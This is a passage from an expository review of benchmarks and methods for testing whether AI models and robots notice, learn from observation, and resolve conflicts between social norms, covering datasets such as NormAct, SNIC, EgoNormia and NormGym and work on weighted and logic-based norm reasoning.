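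For the last row of the table, the researchers tried to automate the choice by training a small model, NormPerceptor, to look at the picture and write a hint for Gemini. This raised the share of trials that met both standards from 24.2% to 46.7%. But NormPerceptor learned from 1,100 artificial images of the same eleven kinds of errand, with example hints by a larger model that had been given the norm. It had to recognize which of eleven familiar norms applied, which is much easier than noticing one norm among thousands. A correct hint also didn't guarantee a good plan. In the bedroom errand, 94% of the hints identified the right norm, yet Gemini met both standards in only 16% of those scenes.

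NormAct is also limited as a measure of fit to context because every scene contains a norm that applies. A robot that asked permission for everything and stood behind any group of people it saw would do well on compliance, but people would find it exasperating. To properly measure whether a robot notices that a norm applies, the researchers would also need scenes in which people stand near the counter without forming a line.

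### Pictures compared with words

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) provides a second benchmark, which can be used to test how much a description helps. It contains 3,272 pairs of pictures for 16 countries. The two pictures in a pair differ in a behavior or detail that matters in the country the pair represents. For example, a plate with four koi fish is an offensive gift in Japan because the words for "four" and "death" sound alike, while a plate with three has no special meaning. The model labels each picture as culturally significant, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly, so random guessing would succeed on one pair in nine.

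GPT-5.2 got 22.7% of pairs right from the pictures alone, 37.8% when a written description accompanied each picture, and 45.3% when the description replaced the picture. Twelve models averaged 18.5%, 27.5% and 32.4% in the same three conditions. Surprisingly, models did better with the description alone than with both. As in NormAct, the descriptions include the relevant details and leave out much of the rest.

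The question is directly about social acceptability, so it doesn't test noticing. It separates seeing from judging to some extent, and GPT-5.2 still got more than half of the pairs wrong when the task required no visual perception. Yerukola and colleagues therefore regard reasoning about norms as the harder barrier, though they warn that their comparison doesn't isolate each cause cleanly. This result conflicts with NormAct less than it seems to, because standing in line and turning off faucets are familiar almost everywhere. The meaning of four fish in Japan is the kind of national detail that models tend to handle less well, as the 90-society survey found.

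Models were also worse at recognizing offensive behavior than significant behavior. Recognizing offensive behavior is more important for a robot, because missing an offense usually does more harm than missing a courtesy.

### Which mug?

The test in *Where Norms and References Collide*, called SNIC, uses only text. Someone in a shared kitchen asks, "Can you pass me a mug?", and the listener has to apply a norm to work out which of three nearby mugs they mean. One is clean and two have leftover coffee. People drink from clean mugs, so the speaker most likely means the clean one. If the speaker were washing up after an event, the same words would probably refer to the dirty ones.

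SNIC has 9,000 scenes of this kind, which a program generated from 51 handwritten ones. They cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms. The norms include serving with clean items, not using decorative items, not cleaning something a person is using, and dealing with hazards first. Each scene also exists in Prolog, a programming language built on facts and rules, where the kitchen becomes *setting(kitchen)* and a clean mug becomes an object with the properties *clean* and *mug*.

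The researchers gave twelve models the plain description, then added the Prolog version, and then added a list of all the norms. These are the percentages of scenes in which some of the models chose the expected object.

| Model | Description | With notation | With notation and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.98 | 59.62 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.58 | 51.41 | 93.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.78 | 45.05 | 80.35 |
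| Llama-3 3B | 33.71 | 12.01 | 26.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 45.0 | 43.6 | 70.5 |

Adding the notation raised GPT-4.1's score by less than 3 points, and then adding the norms raised it by another 40. Nobody tested the norms without the notation, but since the notation alone helped so little, the norms very likely account for nearly all of the improvement.

A more precise description helped a great deal in NormAct but hardly at all in SNIC, probably because SNIC's plain description is already limited to the relevant details. It gives the setting, the task and five to eight objects, with words like "clean" and "dirty" attached. Very little is left to pick out, so only the norm is missing.

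The jump to 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the list of norms nearly supplies the answers. One listed norm is to cook with clean tools. If Jordan is cooking and asks for the mug, and only one mug is clean, the model just has to match two words. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.1 reliably applies a simple norm it has just read, but it shows very little about norms that nobody has mentioned.

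The low scores need just as much caution. The researchers asked 210 participants which objects they would choose, and participants could tick more than one. Of the 120 handwritten scenes, the researchers kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. In the other 69, more than half, people most often chose something else.

Agreement was modest even in the scenes that were kept. The share of answers that named only the expected object ranged from 31.1%, for picking up dirty items in a library before books, to 64.7%, for not cleaning something that a person is using. Across all 460 answers, the share was exactly 50%. Another 34% named the expected object along with others. A model that answered like a typical participant would therefore score between 50% and 84%, depending on how it chose between two plausible objects. GPT-4.1 scored 57% on the larger set,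 which is within that range. On the 51 original scenes, where the comparison with people is more direct, eleven other models scored between 39% and 69%.

SNIC thus offers little evidence that GPT-4.1 is worse than people at using unmentioned norms. It may only be worse at guessing which norm the designers intended. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small, with 2 to 14 billion weights. According to the paper, progress is too fast for a general verdict on language models.

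### Norms in first-person video

People agree with each other much more in Rezaei, Fu and colleagues' *EgoNormia* (2025), which makes its gap between people and models more convincing. The dataset has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The model chooses both the action that best fits the situation's norms and the justification for that action. The questions cover safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and clear communication.

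People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model in the original study did so 54% of the time, or 65% on a subset of 200 questions that the researchers had checked more closely. Most of the models' errors came from misjudging which actions were sensible, and fewer came from misreading the video. This is an easier test of noticing than NormAct because its options include the norm-following action, while a robot at a pickup counter isn't given a list of options.

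Retrieval worked better here than in NormAct. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it received five examples from the most similar situations in the dataset, but only to 41.3% with random examples. The examples were questions of the same kind, set in comparable scenes, so they showed how a norm applies in a particular situation, whereas NormBank's entries are brief and general. The similarity of the examples evidently mattered, which supports the suspicion that NormAct's search returned poor matches. The researchers also tried 11 questions about videos from a robot assistant's point of view. GPT-4o went from one correct answer to five with retrieval, and people got eight, but 11 questions are far too few to support a conclusion.

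In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 543 of the questions in which someone other than the camera wearer was doing something, and changed the fifth option, which is normally "none of the above."

| Fifth option | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 56.7% | 66.9% |
| An action from an unrelated video | 57.5% | 62.6% |
| An action that someone else in the video is performing | 42.4% | 32.4% |

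With the original options, the newer Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-4o. When the options included what another person was doing, Gemini chose that action in 51.6% of cases and its accuracy fell by half. Adding an unrelated action instead had little effect, so the extra option alone can't explain the drop.

Copying other people is often a sensible way to follow a norm. If everyone in a reading room is whispering, a newcomer should whisper too. But copying leads to mistakes when the others have a different role. Jung and colleagues note that copying isn't always an error in real scenes, so they built a benchmark of 1,000 questions around roles that two people can't fill at once. In one photograph, taken from behind home plate at a baseball game, the right action is the umpire's, so a model that chooses to bat is clearly wrong.

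GPT-5.4 answered 66.1% of these questions correctly and GPT-4o only 26.7%, slightly below chance. A person who tried 200 got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3% of the time when the correct response was to watch or wait, but only 50.9% of the time when it was to do something. Models did better when told not to choose another person's action, but they still scored far below the human. Few of the questions are about norms as such, but many norms apply only to people in a certain role, and a robot that confuses its role with a bystander's will activate the wrong ones.

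### What an explicit system would have to recognize

None of these papers tested an explicit norm system, and there seems to be no published result for one on NormAct, SNIC or EgoNormia. The closest is the NormBank condition in NormAct, where a program looked up written norms for each scene. But the norms only went into a language model's prompt, and nothing forced the planner to follow them.

SNIC would be the easiest place to start, since its scenes already exist as Prolog facts. A program with the nine norms written as rules could look up the task, find the mugs and pick the clean one. It should score close to 100%, because the designers generated the scenes from the same norms. We would learn about as much from that score as from GPT-4.1's 99.6%, because in both cases someone else has already worked out that Jordan is cooking and that one mug is dirty.

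The planner applies an explicit norm automatically once the norm's conditions hold, so it won't overlook the norm while carrying out a task. The difficulty is establishing that the conditions hold. In 2019 Malle and colleagues listed the room, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role among the elements of a context. They considered the relations between these elements the part that was out of reach for machines.

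They had two reasons. Some relations last a second and others an hour, so the robot has to watch on several time scales at once. There are also too many possible relations to check. A scene with 20 people and objects has 380 ordered pairs, and if each pair could stand in any of ten relations, the robot would have 3,800 possible facts to check before considering groups of three.

They proposed narrowing the search. A robot could guess the context from its memory of what usually appears in a place, then check only the few relations relevant to that guess. Designers could also confine the robot to a nursing home or a cafeteria and give it a list of telltale signs for the situations that occur there. If someone gave it a goal that matched none of its duties in the current context, it could ask for clarification. These measures are reasonable, but they simplify the problem by limiting what the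 robot can do. On its campus tour, for example, Pepper only had to tell kitchens from libraries, not work out what the people in them were doing.

Today's picture-describing models help identify relations, but the NormViz results suggest that they still miss details that a short sentence would have supplied. An explicit system that relied on such a model for perception would miss the same details. It would have an advantage in identifying its own role, because its designers can store that role as a fact, so a library robot, for example, would have no reason to classify itself as a reader.

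On NormAct's errands, a system with explicit norms would probably do better than language models on the chores and worse on the encounters with people, but this is a guess because no one has tested one. Putting back the mop, washing the dish and turning off the faucet depend on the state of an object. A robot that has picked up a mop has a record of doing so, and a stored norm could keep "return the mop" among its goals until the mop is back in place. Without a hint, the three language models complied with these norms in 0%, 0% and 21.3% of trials. Not interrupting a conversation depends on seeing that two people are talking and that a third is free, and the models complied with this norm in 68.7% of trials.

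The most useful version of that experiment would run the explicit system twice on the same scenes, once with correct labels for every object, person and relation, and once with only the pictures. The difference between the two scores would measure how much compliance the system loses by failing to recognize the context.

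## Learning a local norm that no text contains

The common room of a care home has rules that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues introduce their NormGym benchmark with the example of a new employee in such a room, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. A care robot would have the same problem. A language model may have absorbed a lot about care homes in general, but no text mentions that the armchair by the window in this one belongs to Mrs. Novak. A robot with an explicit norm system can store that rule, but only after finding it out. If nobody tells the robot, it has to learn the rule from how people behave and what they object to, which is normative competence in Hadfield's narrower sense.

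### What a newcomer can observe

Most of the time, a newcomer sees people complying with norms. This evidence is plentiful and easy to get, but it doesn't distinguish norms from preferences. On a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. Malle and colleagues point to two clues that only the line reflects a norm. People wait in much the same way but eat in many different ways, and waiting is a sacrifice, since everyone would rather get their ice cream immediately.

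Prohibitions are harder to learn this way, because people who obey them usually do nothing an observer could notice. If nobody sits in the armchair by the window, it might be off limits, or the spot might be drafty. The robot learns something only when a person has a reason to sit there and doesn't, for example when a tired visitor stands next to the empty chair. To recognize that as evidence, the robot has to know that the visitor would like to sit down.

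Compliance also shows what is allowed. If a nurse sits in another chair and nobody minds, that chair is probably free for anyone. This inference works only if people normally react to violations.

A sanction against someone else shows that a norm exists, and its intensity suggests how strongly people demand compliance, but it often doesn't show which norm was broken. If a resident snaps at a nurse who is carrying a tray past the television at seven in the evening, the problem could be the tray, the television or the hour. Sanctions are also rare in communities where most people comply, and as Malle and colleagues point out, those are the communities where one would want an artificial agent to learn. Praise for complying with a norm, such as standing in line, is even rarer.

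When the robot itself is rebuked, it knows exactly what it was doing and why, but someone has had to put up with the violation. Malle and colleagues don't want robots to learn what is appropriate by experimenting on people, so a good learner should learn as much as possible by watching others.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

NormGym tests this in a simulated grid world seen from above. A newcomer joins a community of scripted agents in one of ten layouts, such as a café or a library, and has to reach two goals in sequence, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm applies to everybody. The norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training text. Researchers call such norms "silly rules," and human communities have many, including dress codes and greetings.

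| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Line up at the counter in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | No more than two people in the marked zone |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step the model receives a picture and a text description, moves one square or waits, and writes its best guess about the norm with a confidence score. Agents are physically able to break the norm, but a red cross marks the violator for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent being penalized.

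The model then takes three tests in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen, and can no longer revise its guess. The researchers arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A model passes only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm, so it can't pass by standing still. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new layouts |
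|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Four smaller models each passed between 0% and 3.3% of the café tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had more trouble finding out the norm than following it (last row). What the models learned carried over fairly well to new layouts. The ranking of the top two is less certain than the decimals suggest, because the three café tests for each norm depend on the same guess, and the 150 tests therefore include only 50 separate attempts at learning.

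The researchers also trained conventional reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards and penalties without producing a statement of the norm. They trained one program per norm, for a million steps each. The two versions passed 8.0% and 12.7% of the café tests. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing else. When trained without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached nearly all their goals in the café but still broke the norm in most tests. The penalties seem to have mainly trained them to avoid moving.

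Each of the language models' guesses is a readable sentence that comes from the model's recent experience rather than its weights, so it is not an absorbed norm. The guesses are not quite an explicit norm system either, because they are only added to the prompt, like the norms retrieved in NormAct.

### How well people do

The human score of 88% is far higher than any model's, but Li and colleagues collected it to show that the tasks are solvable, not to measure average human ability. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and only the best result for each norm counted. If every attempt either passed or failed, and people passed 41% of the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts would pass is 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%. The reported score could therefore be 88% even if the average person did worse than Claude Opus 5.

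The simulation is also easier than a care home because the norm never changes, every violation brings an immediate and public penalty, and the other agents follow scripts. A real colleague might not mention a violation until the end of the shift, or might overlook a friend's. But NormGym is harder in one way, because real norms often have reasons that make them easier to guess. A model could guess that residents with walkers go first in the snack line, but it has no way to guess that the line should zigzag.

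### Why watching others helped so little

To track what the models learned, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every guess at every step against the true norm. People who checked a sample agreed with about 70% of the grades. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then leveled off below full accuracy, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting new evidence.

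The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept this guess until it got a penalty itself.

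In NormGym, every violation gets a penalty, so just one of those moves would have disproved the belief. The evidence against it would be overwhelming even in a lenient community. If people let nine out of ten violations pass, independently each time, the probability that 173 in a row would go unpunished is 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million.

The test's design may have contributed to the difference in how models responded to their own penalties and to other agents'. The prompt kept a written record of the model's own recent penalties. Another agent's penalty appeared only as a red cross in the picture that disappeared at the next step, so a model that didn't write about it right away had no record of it. Li and colleagues don't list this among their limitations. The experiment is worth repeating with both kinds of penalty written down, though that alone probably wouldn't have helped in the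 case of the 173 moves, where there were no penalties to record.

Models also tended to add rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often wrote four or more rules per guess. Of all the rules it stated, 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions, and another 29% only repeated the instructions. For one norm, it correctly inferred that the line at the counter bends to the left, but it also invented an exit route and several areas to avoid. The tests wouldn't necessarily penalize this, since someone who avoids too many places can still reach the door. In a care home, a robot that followed such invented rules would take strange detours and might not fetch something from an accessible corner.

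### Training a small model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tried to train the ability. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four families. In training, the model had to pick the right norm from a list, choose a permitted action, or judge whether another agent's action would break the norm.

| Training | Café tests passed |
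|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Judging others' actions | 0.0% |
| Choosing permitted actions | 2.0% |
| Picking the norm | 3.9% |
| Choosing and judging together | 13.7% |

The 13.7% is seven of 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. The model did learn the exercises. Training on judgments raised its accuracy in judging unfamiliar norms from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. But the training didn't help it find and follow a norm on its own, and its guesses still hardly changed when it watched others. The result is weak evidence about larger models, which start from a much higher level.

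### Copying habits along with norms

A second experiment used conversation instead of movement. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small language model into a community that debates difficult exam questions. The community follows one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble." If the model's message follows the norm, the members share their reasoning, which helps the model answer correctly. Otherwise they reply "No response." Unlike NormGym's red cross, this reply doesn't reveal that a norm was the problem.

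A newcomer that could look back at the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it used a version of the much stronger Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added modules in which a model studies the members' messages and edits the newcomer's message before it is sent. One kind only makes the message resemble the members' messages. Another first writes down the norm it infers, and a third compares messages that got replies with messages that didn't. The modules helped considerably, but how much depended on the type of norm and the model.

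The researchers also gave the members some habits that nobody enforced, such as using the words "side" and "velmish." The modules copied these too, and those that followed the real norm better copied more. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Modules that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less, but explicit penalties for unnecessary copying didn't stop it. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who imitate pointless actions because they take them to be norms, and do so less when there is another explanation.

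GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check in NormGym. The researchers took eight norms that it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test for six of them. One of the other two norms prohibited using a door, and the model mistook the pauses for a rule about lining up and giving way.

If every member of a community follows both the norm and the habit, a newcomer cannot tell the two apart by watching them. It has to see someone skip the habit without being penalized. In NormGym, the newcomer provides this evidence itself whenever it moves without pausing and gets no penalty. A newcomer that copies everything from the start never learns which behaviors are optional.

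### Eliminating rules one at a time

Instead of asking a language model for its best guess, a program can keep a list of possible rules and calculate how well each one fits what people do. Suppose a care robot has seen the resident snap at the nurse with the tray, and considers three explanations:

- Television: don't walk in front of the television.
- Tray: don't carry trays through the room.
- Evening: don't walk through the room after six.

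The robot assumes that exactly one of these is the rule, and that residents object to 80% of violations and to nothing else. The rebuke fits all three equally well, so each starts with a probability of one third. Each time the robot then sees someone break a candidate rule without being rebuked, it multiplies that rule's probability by 0.2, the chance that a violation passes without comment, and rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

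| Event | Television | Tray | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident rebukes the nurse | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| At noon, an aide carries a tray behind the armchairs | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| At eight, a nurse walks behind the armchairs with empty hands | 71% | 14% | 14% |

Two ordinary walks through the room have more than doubled the probability of the television rule without the robot having to annoy anyone. If residents objected to every violation, as the agents in NormGym do, each walk would have eliminated a rule completely and only the television rule would be left.

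But suppose the real rule, which the robot didn't consider, is not to walk in front of the television during the news. No harm is done at first, because the robot's television rule is only a little too strict. Then a visitor walks in front of the screen at three in the afternoon and nobody minds. The robot multiplies the probability of the television rule by 0.2 as well, and all three rules return to their starting 33%, even though the robot now has good evidence against each of them. If it had assumed that residents always object, all three would be at zero and the calculation would break down, which would at least reveal the problem. A designer could add a fourth option, "some other rule," which would give the robot a reason to ask someone but wouldn't tell it what the other rule was.

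### Inferring rules from what people want

The example depends on a rebuke. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, showed that a program can learn norms without seeing any sanctions. Their simulated agents collect apples near a river that gradually gets dirty, which slows the growth of new apples. Some agents have the role of cleaner or farmer. A newcomer assumes that the others share a set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. It considers 68 possible rules, each with a starting probability of 5%, and updates each one by Bayes' rule:

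new probability ∝ probability of the observed action if the rule holds × old probability

The newcomer finds the middle term by working out what an agent would do if it wanted apples and followed the rule. An agent that walks past a ripe apple on someone else's land gives up a reward, which makes a rule against taking other people's apples more likely. A prohibition can therefore be inferred even when everyone obeys it. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that no existing algorithm could use this kind of information about forgone benefits. The program can use it because it has information about what everyone wants. In a care home, the robot would first have to work out whether the visitor by the armchair is tired and wants to sit down.

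The newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. With five norms in force, it accepted 83% of them on average. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so along with roughly four real norms it accepted about nine false ones. The share of false rules grew as it watched. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the rules it had accepted were real, though it had found only 25% of the norms.

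Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found several reasons for these errors. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody had occasion to break this imaginary rule. Many rules on the list also overlapped, such as those for 30% and 40% dirt. The program updated the probability of each rule separately, because 68 rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets. Evidence for a real rule therefore didn't make a similar false one less likely, whereas in the care home example, evidence for one rule counts against the other two.

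The newcomer also failed to learn that farmers were obliged to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it couldn't distinguish a norm that is hard to follow from one that doesn't exist.

Kasenberg and Scheutz had already worked on that problem in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Their program searches for norms written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always," "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. It favors short formulas that fit the observed behavior much better than they fit random behavior. In one test, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. The program found the right norm in just two of 20 runs when it used only what happened,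 but in all 20 when it used what the agent was trying to do.

This program builds formulas from basic terms such as "the room is clean," so it doesn't need a list of complete rules. Designers still have to supply those terms, so a rule about the news would require a term for the news. Even with the right terms, the program can settle on a different rule from the one being followed. In another test, a robot followed the norm to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The program never recovered it in 20 runs, because "the room is always eventually clean" was shorter and explained the behavior slightly better. Both formulas led to the same behavior in that room, but they might not in a room where someone is asleep and the robot must choose between vacuuming and waiting.

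The method is also slow. A run that took the robot's intentions into account lasted about nine hours, for a single robot in a world with 77 possible states. In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, Kasenberg (2018) adds that a designer should choose only one of the program's results, and leaves learning several norms together to future work. The method in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) can learn the relative importance of several norms, but only if someone provides the norms. It also treats everything the observed person does as permissible, so a robot that watched a careless nurse would learn to be careless.

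There seems to be no published test of these programs on NormGym. A program with all 50 norms on its list would probably find the right one quickly, because every unpunished move would eliminate some of the others. The comparison would be unfair, because the language models had to produce the rule without a list. Even when given a list, the small Qwen model picked the right norm only 16.6% of the time before training and 47.0% after it.

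A language model can propose a rule that no designer thought of, but it is poor at checking the rule against what other people do. A program checks every rule it has, but it is limited to rules that its designers gave it the means to express. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using a language model to supply the program's starting probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's belief about staying six squares away was precise enough for such a program to test, and in NormGym the program would have ruled it out after the first of the 173 moves.

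## Conflicting norms and commands that break a norm

A library robot sees a puddle on the stairs while people are reading nearby. It has learned to keep quiet in the library and to warn people about hazards, and now it can't do both.

In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of duties, a duty to speak and a duty to stay silent combine into a duty to do both at once, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every possible action would also become a duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this "normative explosion" by looking at what the robot can do in its surroundings and choosing the plan that breaks its norms least.

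### Putting a price on each violation

They write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which their norm-learning program also uses, and give it a weight for its importance. At every time step the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and each step of suspension has a cost:

violation cost = Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ × wᵢ × sᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight of norm i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less, and even a violation that never ends adds only a finite amount to the total. Since actions can have several possible outcomes, the program picks the plan with the lowest expected total.

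In this example, the quiet norm has a weight of 3, the hazard norm has a weight of 10, and there is no discounting. The robot can call out at once, drive over and show a warning on its screen, or wait until the readers take a break. The last two columns show what happens if the hazard norm has a lower weight.

| Plan | Violation | Hazard weight 10 | Hazard weight 2 | Hazard weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
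| Call out at once | Quiet norm, 1 step | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Show a warning on the screen | Hazard norm, 1 step | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait for a break | Hazard norm, 2 steps | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The robot calls out with a weight of 10 and uses the screen with a weight of 2. With a weight of 1, calling out is the worst of the three plans. The choice depends on the ratio between the weights, not their absolute sizes, and on the probabilities. If a librarian is 90% likely to put up a sign immediately, the expected penalties for the two silent plans in the first column fall to 1 and 2, and the robot no longer has a reason to call out.

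Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with one person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to someone who is speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200), and not to injure people or let them come to harm (40,000).

| Situation | Cost of the chosen plan | Cost of an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but soon evaporates | Wait: 2.97 | Vacuum it: 200 |
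| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Vacuum it: 200 | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Interrupt, then leave the glass: 103.96 | Vacuum it: 200 |

The 5,001 is the sum of 1 for a dirty floor and 5,000 for a 12.5% chance that the person walks in and gets hurt (0.125 × 40,000). Kasenberg reports that the program's choices matched the researchers' intuitions about what was right, given the norms and their importance.

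The first two choices seem right. In the third case, though, the robot interrupts the call and then leaves broken glass on the floor forever. Interrupting adds only 3.96 to the total penalty. The other 100, which is 1/(1 − 0.99), is the penalty for a room that is never clean again. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, that penalty would be 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. So the choice depends on the discount factor, whose main purpose is to keep the sums finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

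The method also measures a violation by how long it lasts. This works for a dirty floor, but not for a robot that reads a patient's diagnosis aloud in a corridor, because the disclosure takes only a few seconds and can't be undone. In their paper on learning weights, Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that duration is probably not what makes breaking a real moral norm bad, and suggest that other measures could replace it.

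Another difficulty is that violations add up, so enough small ones can outweigh a large one. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a strict ranking as an alternative, in which a lower norm only decides between plans that do equally well on the higher ones. But a robot that ranked safety strictly above cleanliness would let the floor get filthy to reduce the risk of injury by a millionth.

The computation also grows quickly, because each norm doubles the number of combinations of kept and suspended norms that the planner has to consider at every step. Four norms make 16 combinations and twenty make over a million. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, concede that these methods were feasible only in small domains. Their newer program uses no weights. It watches people who follow the norms and treats an action as obligatory if everyone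 in the same situation took it. If people took different actions, it permits each of those and forbids the rest. In a simulated supermarket, it learned to shop without breaking any norms. But without weights, it has little basis for choosing an action in a conflict that none of the people it watched had faced.

### Who sets the weights?

The vacuum cleaner's designers set its numbers, which imply that the robot should accept damage to itself to avoid any risk of injury above 200/40,000, or 0.5%. A safety inspector may think that figure is too high, but can work it out and object. There is unlikely to be one right set of numbers. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, point out that cultures differ in which norms they have and how much weight they give them.

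A robot can also estimate the weights by watching how someone else resolves conflicts. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and should spend as much time as possible in the top left corner, but the cell in between is off limits. One move in five goes in the wrong direction, so passing close to the forbidden cell is risky. The best path depends on how much more weight the agent gives to avoiding that cell than to spending time in the top left corner.

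| Ratio of the weights | Best path |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Straight through the forbidden cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Through the center |
| 9.5 to 14 | Along the far side |
| Above 14 | Give up on the good cell |

The learner watched ten runs of ten steps for one pair of weights from each range. In the first three cases, its estimated weights produced exactly the demonstrator's behavior but weren't always close to the true weights. When the demonstrator gave both norms a weight of 0.5, the learner estimated 0.67 for being in the good cell and 0.33 for avoiding the forbidden one. Any ratio below 1.82 produces the same path, so the demonstrations couldn't correct the estimate. A robot could therefore copy its teacher perfectly in one building but make choices in another that the teacher would never make.

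In the fourth case, the learner mistakenly gave some weight to a norm against entering the good cell. Giving up on a goal because it's too risky can look a lot like avoiding it. The demonstrations also came from the researchers' own planning program. People are less consistent, so their weights would be harder to estimate.

### Exceptions instead of weights

People rarely state their priorities as numbers. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) describes someone whose sister said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables." The listener doesn't need numerical weights to resolve the conflict, because the sister has obviously made an exception.

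Their system infers what a speaker believes from what the speaker has said. A prohibition extends to more specific actions, so a ban on helping to cook includes helping to cook vegetables. An obligation extends to more general ones, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. These conclusions are defaults, which hold unless the speaker later contradicts them.

The order of the statements therefore matters. If the sister first forbids cooking vegetables and then says "you must help cook vegetables," helping becomes obligatory and the rest of the ban stays in place. If she says these in the opposite order, the ban cancels the duty completely, and helping is forbidden too.

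Systems that resolve conflicts often also use a rule that the more specific norm wins. Olson and colleagues show that their system doesn't need this rule. For example, "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" don't conflict, though the second is more specific, because one can cook something else or cook later. The proof assumes that a duty to cook is not a duty to cook any particular thing, which seems right.

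This approach and weights can lead the library robot to act differently. Suppose a librarian tells it on Monday to call out when there is a hazard, and on Tuesday not to talk in the library. Calling out is a kind of talking, so under the logical rules the ban wins, and the robot doesn't warn a reader who is walking toward the puddle. With weights of 3 and 10, it would call out whichever instruction came first. But if the librarian meant to end the spoken warnings, perhaps because the library now has an alarm, the logical system adapts immediately, while the weighted one keeps calling out until somebody changes its weights.

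The logical system also detects only conflicts that follow from the meaning of the statements alone. If the kitchen contains only vegetables and the guests arrive at noon, "you must cook" and "don't cook vegetables in the morning" conflict in practice. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner would detect this conflict when searching for a plan that satisfied both. A robot could combine the two methods, using the rules of exception to determine which norms are in force and the weights to settle any remaining conflict.

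So far, Olson and colleagues resolve conflicts only within the norms of one person or institution. They leave merging different people's norms to future work and assume that people mean what they say. Their evidence in this paper consists of proofs, which don't show how often the system would interpret a real speaker correctly.

### Refusing a command

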